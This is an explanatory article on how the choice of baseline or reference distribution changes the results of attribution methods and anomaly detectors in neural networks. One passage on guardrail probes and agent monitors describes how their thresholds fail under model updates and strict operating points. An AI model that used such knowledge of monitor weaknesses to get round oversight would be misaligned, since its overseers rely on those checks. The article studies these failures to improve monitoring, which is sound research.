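# How the Choice of Baseline Shapes What Interpretability and Anomaly Detection Methods Find

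## What a baseline is and what it decides

A baseline, or reference, is what a method compares a case with before labelling it important, meaningful or unusual. Baselines matter in two neighbouring fields of research on artificial neural networks. Interpretability research tries to understand what a network has learned and why it behaves as it does. Anomaly detection looks for observations that deviate considerably from "some concept of normality" (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020, *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*). In both fields, somebody has to choose the baseline, which may be a blank image, the average over a collection of texts, a set of examples that people have checked, or an earlier version of the same network.

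Suppose a unit in a network outputs 6 for some input. Its values over a large sample of general web text have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation (their typical spread around the mean) of 1, so the 6 is (6 − 1)/1 = 5 standard deviations above the mean. Over a sample of computer code, the mean is 5 and the standard deviation is 2, so the same 6 is only (6 − 5)/2 = 0.5 standard deviations above the mean. If the values follow a bell curve in both samples, fewer than one web text in three million reaches 6, while about three in ten pieces of code do. An alarm set to go off at three standard deviations would flag this input only if web text were the baseline.

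### Networks, activations and logits

A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Its input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. The calculation runs through a series of layers, each made up of many units. In a typical layer, each unit multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple function to the sum, such as one that turns negative sums into zero. The result is the unit's activation. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs are good, but nobody specifies what any single unit should stand for. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people specify how models learn but not what they learn, and that single units often respond to several unrelated things, which is why many methods work with lists of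 activations instead of one unit at a time.

An image classifier computes a final score, called a logit, for each category. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become about 67%, 24% and 9%. Adding 10 to all three leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a single logit means little without the others for comparison.

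A language model does the same for text. It takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax turns these logits into probabilities for the next token. Most current language models are transformers, which keep a list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each position in the text. Every layer adds its results to these numbers. Some of the additions come from attention heads, which carry information from one position to another, and others come from blocks that work on one position at a time. Leaving aside some rescaling steps, the residual stream at any depth is therefore the sum of the token's starting numbers and everything the layers so far have added. The model computes the logits from the residual stream after the last layer.

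### Difference, replacement and distance

The methods use references in three forms. Q denotes a reference distribution, a collection of possible inputs or activations, each with a probability.

**Difference.** Let f(x) be the output to explain for an input x, usually a logit or a predicted quantity. The method subtracts the average output over Q:

f(x) − E[f(r)], with r drawn from Q.

If Q contains a single input x′, the expression becomes f(x) − f(x′), and x′ is called a baseline input. Integrated gradients, a method often applied to image classifiers, uses a single baseline input. Attribution methods divide the difference among the input's features, such as pixels or words, so that the shares add up to it. In a model that outputs a weighted sum of its features, each feature's share is its weight times its value minus its average in Q, so a feature at its average gets a share of zero, however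 large its weight.

The sign of the total difference can depend on the baseline Q. Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a "dog" logit of 4. The difference to attribute to the photograph's features is +3 if Q consists of cat photographs with an average "dog" logit of 1, but −1 if Q consists of other dog photographs with an average of 5.

Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, therefore want users to choose references that match a question of the form "why this result and not that one?" Their example is grading software that gives a student's work a B+. The useful comparison is with submissions that received an A−, the next grade up, rather than with all submissions. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list the usual choices, which are less specific: an input of all zeros, the population mean, random training examples, and something made for the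 type of data, such as a blurred image. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out that there may be no actual case whose output equals the average. If a model gives half of all applicants a 0 and the other half a 1, an explanation relative to the average compares each applicant with a score of 0.5, which no applicant received.

**Replacement.** In ablation, the researcher replaces an activation with a value taken from Q and observes how the output changes, to find out what a component was doing. Suppose that a later layer adds twice the activation of the unit from before, which was 6, to some logit. Replacing the 6 with zero lowers the logit by 12. Replacing it with the web-text mean of 1 lowers the logit by 10, and replacing it with the code mean of 5 lowers it by only 2. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero "an arbitrary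 value to the model", since nothing in training makes it a neutral resting state.

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits an activation into its average over the reference data and its deviation from that average on the current input. It explains that replacing the activation with zero removes both parts, while replacing it with the mean removes only the deviation. The study still used zero for its attention heads, partly because the workable versions of mean replacement often barely separated one group of heads from another. This practical reason leaves open whether mean replacement was a poor tool or the groups really did differ little in the part that varies from input to input.

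**Distance.** A detector measures how far a case lies from Q and compares the result, the anomaly score, with a threshold. In the formal definition that Ruff and colleagues give, a case is an anomaly if its probability density under the law of normal behaviour is at or below a threshold τ. In most applications nobody knows that law, so the detector has to learn it from examples, such as a trusted set of cases that people accept as normal. For a list of activations a₁, a₂ and so on, a simple score is

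s = √[ ((a₁ − μ₁)/σ₁)² + ((a₂ − μ₂)/σ₂)² + … ],

where each μ is a unit's mean in the reference data and each σ its standard deviation. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) applies this formula to the change in activations from one layer to the next, with means and deviations from calibration data. The division by σ matters a good deal. A unit that is 2 away from its mean but usually varies by 2 contributes 1 to the sum under the root. A unit that is 1 away but usually varies by 0.1 contributes 100. So the reference data settle which units count, as well as where the centre lies.

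Different parts of a baseline can come from different sets of examples. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) includes a related score, the Mahalanobis distance, which also accounts for correlations between units. The score takes its mean from safe examples only but estimates the spread from the full training pool.

### Counting alarms

Two numbers summarise how well a detector performs, and a small example with seven files is enough to compute both. Three files are web pages, two are pieces of code, and two are corrupted files that the detector should catch. The detector reads the same unit as before and scores each file by its distance, in standard deviations, from the web-text mean or from the code mean.

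| File | Activation | Score from web text | Score from code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Web page A | 0 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Web page B | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Web page C | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Code D | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Code E | 6 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Corrupted F | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Corrupted G | 7 | 6 | 1 |

With scores from web text and a threshold of 3, the detector flags D, E and G but not the other four. The false-positive rate is the share of normal cases that it flags. If only web pages count as normal, the rate is 0 out of 3. If code counts as normal too, the rate is 2 out of 5, or 40%, even though the scores are the same.

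The other number is the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". Google's *Classification*, a lesson for programmers, explains it as the probability that a randomly chosen positive case ranks above a randomly chosen negative one. For a detector, that means an anomalous case scoring above a normal one. A value of 0.5 is what coin flips would achieve, and 1 is perfect. With web pages as the normal cases there are 2 × 3 = 6 pairs to compare, and the corrupted file scores higher in all six. With code as normal there are four pairs. F loses both of its comparisons and G wins both, so the AUROC is 0.5. The same counting fills in the rest:

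| Scores measured from | Web pages normal | Code normal | Both normal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Web text | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Code | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

The anomaly scores depend on the reference, and the AUROC also depends on a separate decision about which test cases count as normal. An AUROC reported without that decision is hard to interpret.

The AUROC also doesn't depend on a threshold. Adding 3 to every web-text score in the example doesn't change the order of the files, so every AUROC in that row of the table stays the same. But all three web pages then reach the threshold of 3, and the false-positive rate on web pages rises from 0 to 100%.

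Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, studied probes, which are simple classifiers, that flag harmful prompts by reading a language model's activations. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the underlying model with an updated version. The false-positive rate at least doubled in 10 of their 18 main comparisons, and in the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. But the AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of the 18.

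Even without an update, a monitor with a high AUROC can still miss many cases at a strict threshold. One monitor for language-model agents in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) reached an AUROC of 0.957, but caught only 64% of the cases it was meant to catch at a threshold certified to keep false positives to 5%. The target was at least 80%.

Shire and Kim kept the prompts fixed and changed the model, so the probe received activations unlike those it was fitted on. This is a distribution shift, a difference between the data a method is fitted on and the data it is used on. More often the inputs change, as when a detector fitted on web text meets its first code file. Ruff and colleagues give the example of a mean daily temperature below freezing, which is an anomaly in the Amazon rainforest but not in Antarctica. *Out of Context* (2026) argues that a fixed reference distribution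 is poorly suited to telling a real fault from a change of circumstances. One answer is to give each context its own reference, so that the detector compares code with other code. Somebody still has to decide what counts as context, because on a server that should never hold code, the arrival of code may be the event to catch.

### Whether the reference fits, and whether the method works

When a method gives an odd result, there are two things to check: whether the reference fits the question, and whether the method works properly with that reference. In the example above, the arithmetic is correct, but web-text scores separate corrupted files from code no better than chance because web text is the wrong reference for a store of code. If someone chose code as the reference but estimated its mean from three unusual files, the reference would fit the question but the estimate would be poor.

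In *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, a set of three equations used as a standard model of chaos in weather research. Because the equations are known, the researchers could work out from the physics alone what each family of explanation methods should report, given the reference that family uses. The methods fell into three groups, and each group agreed best with the physical answer built to match it. Methods that measure how sensitive the output is to each input had a correlation of roughly zero (−0.08 to 0.02) with methods that have a reference built in. These two groups measure different things, so the low correlation does not show that either is broken.

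Built-in references are easy to miss. One of the methods that Higgs and colleagues tested multiplies each input by the output's sensitivity to it, which in effect compares the input with one of all zeros. In raw coordinates, the Lorenz system never visits that state. Researchers routinely standardise the data first, which includes subtracting the mean from every variable. Zero then becomes the average state, and the explanation has a new reference that nobody consciously chose. Higgs and colleagues note that the Lorenz system is a best case for this kind of checking, because realistic climate models offer no exact equations to compare with.

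Mathematical guarantees about an attribution method don't help with choosing the reference. Merrick and Taly conclude that an attribution can satisfy every axiom its designers wanted and still be irrelevant to what the user wanted to know. Testing the method can also require another reference. The deletion test, a common test of image attributions, replaces the highest-scoring pixels step by step and records how the classifier's output falls. The replaced pixels need new values, and *Back to the Baseline* (2025) proves that, for linear models, one set of attribution methods is optimal when those values are zeros and another set is optimal when they are random noise.

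## Explaining an image classifier: black, blurred, random and averaged baselines

To explain a classifier's output for a photograph, integrated gradients compares it with the output for one baseline image and gives each pixel a share of the difference. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced the method and used an all-black image as the baseline for photographs. Black is still the usual choice. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) calls it standard practice and uses it for its main experiments.

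### From gradients to integrated gradients

The gradient of the output with respect to a pixel measures how fast the output changes when that pixel gets slightly brighter and all the others stay the same. Multiplying a pixel's gradient by its brightness gives a simple score for the pixel, but this fails where the output has levelled off. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its one variable, x, goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so x gets a score of 0, even though moving x from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1.

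Researchers call this problem saturation, and image classifiers have it too. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, plotted a network's output for a series of blends between the baseline and a photograph. The output for the correct category rose quickly, then flattened before the blend reached the full photograph.

Integrated gradients avoids the problem by collecting slopes all the way from the baseline to the input. Let x be the input, x′ the baseline, and α a number that goes from 0 to 1. The points

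x′ + α(x − x′)

form a straight line from x′ to x. With a black baseline, the point at α = 0.3 is the photograph at 30% of its brightness. Along this line each pixel i changes at the rate xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so by the chain rule the output changes at the rate

(x₁ − x′₁) × ∂f/∂x₁ + (x₂ − x′₂) × ∂f/∂x₂ + …

Adding up these changes from α = 0 to α = 1 gives the whole difference f(x) − f(x′). Each term belongs to one pixel, and the total of that term along the line is the pixel's attribution:

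IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

This is the pixel's distance from the baseline times its average slope along the line. In the example with one variable, the slope is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second. The average slope is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so x gets an attribution of 1, which is the full change in the output.

The attributions of all the pixels add up to f(x) − f(x′) for any baseline, a property called completeness. A computer approximates the integral by averaging the slopes at evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points are usually enough to come within 5%. They advise users to check the approximation by comparing the sum of the attributions with the difference in outputs, and to add points if the two are not close.

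Other paths from x′ to x also satisfy completeness, but they divide the total differently. In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) use a path that brings in the large shapes of a photograph before its fine texture, because the straight line tends to pick up noisy gradients. The main argument for the straight line is symmetry, which requires equal attributions for two features that are interchangeable in the function and have equal values in both the input and the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that no other single path guarantees this.

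Other researchers later found counterexamples to the original claims that the method is unique. In response, *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives four sets of axioms, each of which only integrated gradients satisfies within a class of attribution methods. But these results concern how to divide the difference after someone has chosen the baseline x′.

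### Three baselines with the same output

The function f = x₁ × x₂ outputs 6 at the input (2, 3). Its slope with respect to x₁ is x₂, and its slope with respect to x₂ is x₁.

The line from (0, 0) runs through the points (2α, 3α). The slope for x₁ is 3α, which averages 1.5, so x₁ gets 2 × 1.5 = 3. The slope for x₂ is 2α, which averages 1, so x₂ gets 3 × 1 = 3.

With a baseline of (2, 0), x₁ stays the same along the whole line, so its attribution is 0. The slope for x₂ is always 2, so x₂ gets 3 × 2 = 6. With a baseline of (0, 3), the roles are swapped, so x₁ gets 6 and x₂ gets 0.

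| Baseline | Output at baseline | Attribution of x₁ | Attribution of x₂ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| (2, 0) | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| (0, 3) | 0 | 6 | 0 |

Every row satisfies completeness and has an output near zero at the baseline, as Sundararajan and colleagues recommend. Yet x₁'s share of the output is half, none or all, depending on the baseline. Users therefore need to take the baseline into account, even though a near-zero output there is meant to let them read the attributions as shares of the output without doing so.

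Each row can be the right answer to some question. Suppose x₁ is the price of a product, x₂ the number sold, and f the revenue. A shop that wants to know how much revenue it gained by selling three items instead of none should use (2, 0) as the baseline, because the price is 2 in both cases. The method then attributes all 6 to the number sold.

Sundararajan and colleagues want a baseline to produce a near-zero output and also to convey "a complete absence of signal". They point out that a tiny, carefully designed change to a photograph of a microscope can reduce the classifier's score for "elephant" to zero, but this picture, used as a baseline, would leave its own traces in the explanation of an elephant photograph. Black images and images of random noise both contain no objects, but the researchers expected black to give cleaner pictures of edges.

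### Why black and zero are not "missing"

The first factor in the formula, xᵢ − x′ᵢ, is zero when the pixel and the baseline are both black, so the attribution is zero whatever the network does with that pixel. Sturmfels and colleagues show the effect on Inception V4, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. It correctly recognises a killer whale, but the attribution map leaves the black parts of the whale unmarked. Any baseline of a single colour has this problem with pixels of that colour, so a white baseline would leave the whale's white patches unmarked.

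A baseline is meant to represent "nothing there", so if the baseline is black, black pixels should get no credit. This is a problem in a photograph of a killer whale, where black pixels are part of the whale.

Sturmfels and colleagues make the same point with a medical example. Suppose a model estimates a patient's risk from several measurements and has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. With a baseline of all zeros, a patient's blood sugar of 0 gets no share of the high risk because it matches the baseline, even though that level would be fatal. The zero in the baseline was supposed to represent a missing measurement, but the model treats it as a real one.

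Integrated gradients is based on a theory of cost sharing from economics, which doesn't have this difficulty because a participant can stay out of a shared project. Most networks, however, need a number for every pixel, and any number used for a missing pixel is also a brightness that a real pixel can have.

Myana and colleagues tested their variant of integrated gradients on two networks with twelve alternative baselines. Constant baselines gave results close to those of the zero default, while other kinds of baseline changed the results more. They conclude that their comparisons with other methods still hold because every method used the same baseline. That would follow if a new baseline changed every method's results by similar amounts, but they tested the alternative baselines only on their own method.

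### Far, blurred and random baselines

Sturmfels and colleagues compared four baselines that are not a single colour. The maximum-distance baseline takes, for each pixel, the allowed value farthest from the actual one. On a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white), a pixel of 40 gets a baseline of 255 and a pixel of 200 gets a baseline of 0. Every pixel is at least half the scale away from its baseline, so none gets a score of zero merely because of its colour. But this baseline is a high-contrast negative of the photograph that still shows the whale's outline, so it represents missing information poorly.

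A blurred copy of the photograph is closer to what people mean by missing detail. Each baseline pixel is a weighted average of the original pixel and its neighbours. Smooth areas barely change when blurred, while edges and texture change more and tend to get more credit. The middle of a large, evenly black flank would again get very little.

The other two baselines are random. The uniform baseline draws every pixel independently, with all values equally likely. The Gaussian baseline adds random noise to the photograph, and the user decides how strong the noise is. With either baseline, some pixels land close to the photograph's values by chance and get low scores as a result. A second draw would give low scores to different pixels.

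### Averaging over many baselines

The natural remedy for accidents of this kind is to draw many baselines and average the results. Gabriel Erion and colleagues turned this into a method called expected gradients, which replaces the baseline input x′ with a reference distribution D:

EGᵢ = E[(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′))], with x′ drawn from D and α drawn evenly from 0 to 1.

To compute expected gradients, a program draws a baseline from a distribution D, picks a random point on the line between that baseline and the input, multiplies the gradient there by the input minus the baseline, and averages over many draws. The attributions add up to f(x) minus the average output over D. If D is the training data, the program compares the photograph with hundreds of other photographs. The training images supply typical values for each pixel, so nobody has to decide which colour means "missing".

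Sturmfels and colleagues ask whether averaging over D only postpones the problem, since someone still has to choose D. The product example suggests that it does. If D contains the baselines (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 3) in equal numbers, the average attribution is (3, 3). If 80% of D is (2, 0) and the other two make up 10% each, it is (0.9, 5.1). Similarly, the most common kind of picture in a training set has the most influence on what counts as a typical pixel.

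Averaging over baselines doesn't fully remove the problem with the baseline colour. In a model that outputs a weighted sum, a pixel at the average of D still gets zero attribution, just as a black pixel does with a black baseline. In a deep network, the slopes vary from one line to the next, so the positive and negative differences may not cancel exactly.

The choice of D also affects how smooth a map looks. When D is Gaussian noise centred on the photograph, expected gradients is very similar to SmoothGrad, an older method that averages gradients over noisy copies of an image to get cleaner maps. Using this noise assumes that pixels vary independently, but neighbouring pixels in real images nearly always resemble each other. Sturmfels and colleagues suggest that SmoothGrad's maps may be smooth because of this assumption. Expected gradients also converges more slowly than integrated gradients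 with one baseline. With the same number of samples, the sum of its attributions is further from the total that completeness requires.

### Removal tests and the values they fill in

To compare the baselines, Sturmfels and colleagues computed attributions for 1,000 photographs that Inception V4 had classified correctly. They then ran the deletion test with each baseline's ranking of the pixels and measured how much of the original logit for the correct category remained. A good ranking makes the logit fall fast. They replaced the deleted pixels with either mean values or a blurred version of the photograph, and included a random ranking as a control.

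Baselines drawn from the training data and from uniform noise did better than most of the others. The blurred baseline did as well as these two when the test also replaced pixels by blurring them. Sturmfels and colleagues wondered whether the uniform noise baseline would likewise do better if the test replaced pixels with uniform noise, and whether the training data baseline would do better if the test replaced them with parts of other photographs. They left both experiments for future work.

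A simple example shows why one should expect such an advantage. Suppose the output is the sum of two pixels, A = 200 and B = 100, whose blurred values are 190 and 20. Integrated gradients attributes 200 to A and 100 to B with a black baseline, but 10 to A and 80 to B with the blurred baseline, so the two baselines rank the pixels in opposite orders. Each attribution equals the drop in output when that pixel is replaced with its baseline value. The black baseline's ranking therefore scores better when the test removes pixels by blackening them, and the blurred baseline's ranking scores better when the test blurs them.

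If a model is a weighted sum of its pixels, integrated gradients predicts exactly how the output changes when each pixel is replaced with its baseline value. The removal test also replaces pixels with reference values, so it favours attributions that use those values as their baseline. *Back to the Baseline* reached its result about zeros and noise for the same class of models. The advantage may be smaller in deep networks, which are not weighted sums, but the blur result on Inception V4 fits the pattern.

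In a second test, the researchers replaced a box of pixels around the centre of mass of each attribution map, because a single pixel's neighbours reveal most of what it contained. All the baselines performed about equally, and only slightly better than a map of random noise. The object is usually in the middle of a photograph, so even a random map tends to have its centre of mass near the object.

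Sundararajan and colleagues raised another objection to removal tests in 2017. A photograph with thousands of replaced pixels is unlike anything in the training data, so the score may fall because the image is strange rather than because the pixels mattered. The same objection applies to the method under test, since its blends of a baseline and a photograph are also unlike real photographs.

One response is to remove the pixels from the training images as well and train a new network on what is left. Retraining takes a lot of computing and can mislead in a different way. Suppose two features carry the same information and the original network uses only the first. An attribution method that correctly identifies the first will score poorly, because the new network can learn to use the second.

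### A convincing map of the wrong thing

Skipping the tests and choosing the baseline whose map best outlines the object can go wrong, as Sturmfels and colleagues showed with an altered version of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits from 0 to 9. They changed a patch in the top left corner of every image so that its brightness identified the digit. For a digit y, the brightness was 255 × y/9, which is 85 for a 3 and about 198 for a 7.

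A network trained on these images reached an accuracy of more than 99%. The researchers compared a map from an edge detector with some smoothing, which doesn't use the network, with one from expected gradients, using the training data as the reference. The edge detector's map traced the strokes of the digit, while the expected gradients map highlighted the corner. Removing the patch from the test images confirmed that the network relied heavily on it, although the edge detector's map would look like the better explanation to most people.

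A black baseline can miss the patch's influence. For the digit 0, the patch's brightness is 255 × 0/9 = 0, so it is black. Integrated gradients with a black baseline must then give the corner a score of zero, even though this network uses the dark corner to recognize a 0. With the training data as the reference, most of the comparison images have a brighter corner, so the difference can show up in the map.

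A second set of altered digits undermines another common check. Many researchers expect a trained network and a network with random weights to produce different attribution maps, since a method that gives the same map for both may not depend on the network. Sturmfels and colleagues scattered noise over each digit image and encoded the answer in the noise's brightness. On these images, expected gradients produced similar maps for a random network and for one with over 99% accuracy. The maps for the trained network were right, because the useful information was spread across the whole image. Both sets of digits are artificial, as the researchers acknowledge, and with ordinary photographs nobody knows in advance what the correct map should look like.

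### Letting the question choose

If no test can determine which baseline is best, one option is to start from the user's question, as Merrick and Taly advise. *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation* (2026) takes this approach furthest. It drops the requirement that the model's output for the baseline be near zero, partly because an object detector's box outputs for a black image aren't. It allows any image as the baseline, as long as users understand that the attributions explain only the difference between that image and the input. This is consistent with the mathematics, but it leaves users entirely responsible for finding a baseline that makes the difference worth explaining.

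*Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) chooses a baseline for one medical task, classifying tissue slides as tumour or non-tumour. The classifier receives each slide as a set of small patches, each already converted into a list of numbers. A baseline of all zeros may have an unintended meaning in this format. The dataset average is skewed towards the more common class, and random patches may come from the same class as the slide being explained. For a tumour slide, the method therefore takes its baseline patches from non-tumour slides.

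That suits a pathologist who wants to know why the classifier called this slide a tumour and not healthy tissue. It also means that features common to both kinds of tissue will tend to get small scores, even if the classifier needs them. The paper describes the resulting maps as clearer and easier to interpret, but this judgement calls for the same caution as the neat outlines of the digits.

### Weighting the candidates

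Another approach is to combine several baselines, weighting each according to how the classifier responds when pixels are masked. Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients*, use six: black, white, the photograph's median colour, the average colour of its four corners, and two images of random noise. For each baseline they compute an ordinary integrated gradients map, then mask pixels, starting with the highest-ranked, until the classifier's score falls by half. The fewer pixels this takes, the more weight the baseline gets, so one that needs 1,000 masked pixels counts three times as much as one that needs 3,000. The final map is the weighted average of the six maps.

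The weighted average beat an equal average on all seven image classifiers. The deletion score, which is lower when the classifier's confidence falls faster as pixels are removed, improved by 27% on average. On the ResNet101 network, it fell from 0.057 to 0.037. A second score, which measures how many of the top-ranked pixels lie inside an outline of the object, improved by about 12% on average. The weighted average was slower, taking 3.45 seconds per image instead of 0.60.

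The gain in the deletion score is weaker evidence than it looks, because the method picks its weights using the same kind of test, masking pixels and measuring how far the classifier's score falls. The program also needs a "neutral" value for the masked pixels, so an unweighted baseline helps decide the weights of the other six. The overlap with the object's outline doesn't have this circularity, but as Tran and colleagues acknowledge, it measures agreement with the annotated object, not what caused the output. A correct map for the altered digits would have scored badly on this measure.

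The equal average in these experiments, which the paper calls expected gradients, uses the same kind of constant and noise images, not photographs, so the results don't show how the weighted method compares with expected gradients over training images. Each photograph also gets its own weights, so two maps from the same classifier may rest on different comparisons, one mostly with black and the other mostly with white. Anyone comparing the maps would need to see the weights as well.

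### Starting from an undecided prediction

*FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) specifies the prediction that the reference should produce, rather than prescribing a baseline image. This prediction is uniform, based on the idea that a classifier with no information should have no preference. It gives every category the same probability, which is 0.1% each for the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet photograph collection. It also has maximum entropy, meaning that it is as spread out as a prediction can be.

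The algorithm starts with the photograph and changes it in small steps that move the prediction towards the uniform one. The planned route is the shortest under the Fisher–Rao distance, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The square roots of the probabilities are the coordinates of a point on a sphere, and the shortest route is an arc. With two categories, the halfway point between near certainty, (1, 0), and the uniform prediction, (0.5, 0.5), is about (0.85, 0.15), whereas the midpoint of a straight line would be (0.75, 0.25). At each step the algorithm computes the gradients for the changed photograph, and it adds them up along this route much as integrated gradients does along its line.

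Martino and Tschiatschek compared FRInGe with ten other methods on six ImageNet classifiers. FRInGe did best on a score that measures whether the sizes of the attributions match the changes in the classifier's confidence as pixels appear. It had the highest average score on five of the six networks, with 0.597 on ResNet-18 against 0.443 for ordinary integrated gradients. On the usual tests of inserting and deleting pixels, the best of the ten other methods was BlurIG, which starts with a blurred image and gradually sharpens it. Those tests hid pixels by blurring them, and Martino and Tschiatschek think this may have favoured BlurIG. The blurred baseline had also done well on the blur test six years earlier.

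The algorithm often fails to reach the uniform prediction. It limits how far the image may change in each step, but even without this limit, the final predictions on ResNet-50 had an average Kullback–Leibler divergence of 2.435 from uniform. A prediction spread evenly over about 88 of the 1,000 categories would have the same divergence. On ResNet-18 the average was 0.148, which corresponds to about 862 categories. The divergence tended to be larger with the limit on.

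FRInGe's attributions explain the difference between the photograph and whatever image the algorithm ended on, and their sum can also be inaccurate. On ResNet-50, with the limit on, the sum missed that difference by 42% on average. FRInGe also took 5 to 22 times as long as integrated gradients with 300 steps.

Even if the algorithm always reached a uniform prediction, that prediction would still be a choice of reference, and its meaning would depend on the list of labels. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 categories are dog breeds and one is the killer whale. A uniform prediction then gives a 10% chance of a dog and a 0.1% chance of a killer whale. If someone merges the breeds into a single category without changing the photographs, the uniform prediction gives dogs and killer whales the same chance, 1 in 901.

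A faster version of Martino and Tschiatschek's method lumps together all the categories except the predicted one. The maximum-entropy prediction for two groups would be 50% each, but they set the reference at 0.1% for the predicted category and 99.9% for the rest, which matches an even spread over the original 1,000 categories. They say that what counts as an uninformative prediction depends on the problem, and that other references may suit other purposes, such as one that favours a particular rival category or represents a tie between two. A user who picks a rival category is asking, as the pathologist does, why the classifier chose one label over another.

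Many different images can produce the same prediction but lead to different attributions when used as baselines. The baselines (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 3) all had an output of 0 but divided the credit in three different ways. In FRInGe, the image at the end of the route depends on settings such as the step limits and a preference for smooth changes, so those settings partly shape the attributions, as the choice of a black image did.

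## Explaining predictions from tables of numbers: which population to compare with

Suppose a bank's model gives a loan applicant a 30% risk of default, and the bank refuses the loan. Any explanation of the 30% compares this applicant with some group of people. If the average predicted risk is 12% among all applicants, 6% among those the bank accepted and 26% among people with a similar income and job, the applicant's features have to account for 18, 24 or 4 percentage points, depending on the group chosen. Income may explain much of the first two gaps, but it can explain little of the third, because everyone in that group earns about the same. Similarly, an explanation of a predicted house price could compare the house with every house in the city or only with those in the same neighbourhood.

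Tables of numbers have no obvious equivalent of a black image. Zero can be a meaningful value, such as the income of someone who earns nothing or the age of a baby. Methods for such data therefore often draw their baseline from a population of actual cases.

### Shapley values

Many of these methods use Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a fair way to divide a group's earnings among its members. Applied to a model, the members are the features. Let v(S) be the model's output when someone knows only the features in the set S. The features become known one at a time, and each gets credit for the change in v at its turn. A feature's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. For the first of two features, it is

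φ₁ = ½[v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½[v({1, 2}) − v({2})].

The first bracket is feature 1's credit when it comes first, and the second is its credit when it comes last. In every order, the changes add up to v with all features minus v with none, so Shapley values satisfy completeness, as integrated gradients does. Ten features have 3,628,800 possible orders, so software usually uses sampling or shortcuts for particular kinds of model.

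The model still needs a number for every feature, including the ones that count as unknown. There are three common ways to supply it:

- A fixed baseline uses the same values every time, such as zeros.
- The marginal distribution draws the missing values from the whole dataset, whatever the known values are.
- The conditional distribution draws them only from cases that share the known values.

If the only known feature is an income of $20,000, a mortgage drawn from the marginal distribution may be that of someone who earns $200,000, while one drawn from the conditional distribution will be that of someone who earns about $20,000.

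An example from Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, shows how much this matters. The model is f = x₁, so it ignores x₂. Both features are 0 in half of all cases and 1 in the other half, and they always agree. For a case with the values (1, 1), the results are:

| Missing values from | v(∅) | v({1}) | v({2}) | v({1, 2}) | Attribution of x₁ | Attribution of x₂ |
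| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Marginal distribution | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Conditional distribution | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Switching from the fixed baseline to the marginal distribution changes the total because the average output is 0.5, not 0. Switching from the marginal to the conditional distribution keeps the total at 0.5 but gives half of it to x₂, which the model never uses. This happens because x₂ = 1 implies x₁ = 1, so v({2}) rises to 1.

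### True to the model or true to the data

In 2017 Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee released SHAP, now a widely used software package for Shapley values. They defined the values with the conditional distribution but used the marginal one as an easier approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal distribution should have been the definition. They distinguish an applicant's true income from the number in the model's income field. Somebody could change the number without changing anything about the applicant, and an explanation of the model should measure how such a change affects the output. Changing x₂ never affects f = x₁, so x₂ should get a Shapley value of zero. This argument doesn't depend on why the two features agree in the real world.

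Other researchers object that the marginal distribution produces impossible cases. In the example it combines x₁ = 1 with x₂ = 0, which never happens. That is harmless for f = x₁, but consider the model

g = x₁ + 4x₁(1 − x₂).

The two models give the same output for every case that can occur, (0, 0) and (1, 1), but g outputs 5 at the impossible input (1, 0). For the case (1, 1), the marginal attributions for g are 1.5 and −1, while the conditional ones are still 0.25 and 0.25. Someone auditing the software might want to know about the strange behaviour at (1, 0), but an applicant would be baffled by a score of −1 that depends on an input their case can never involve.

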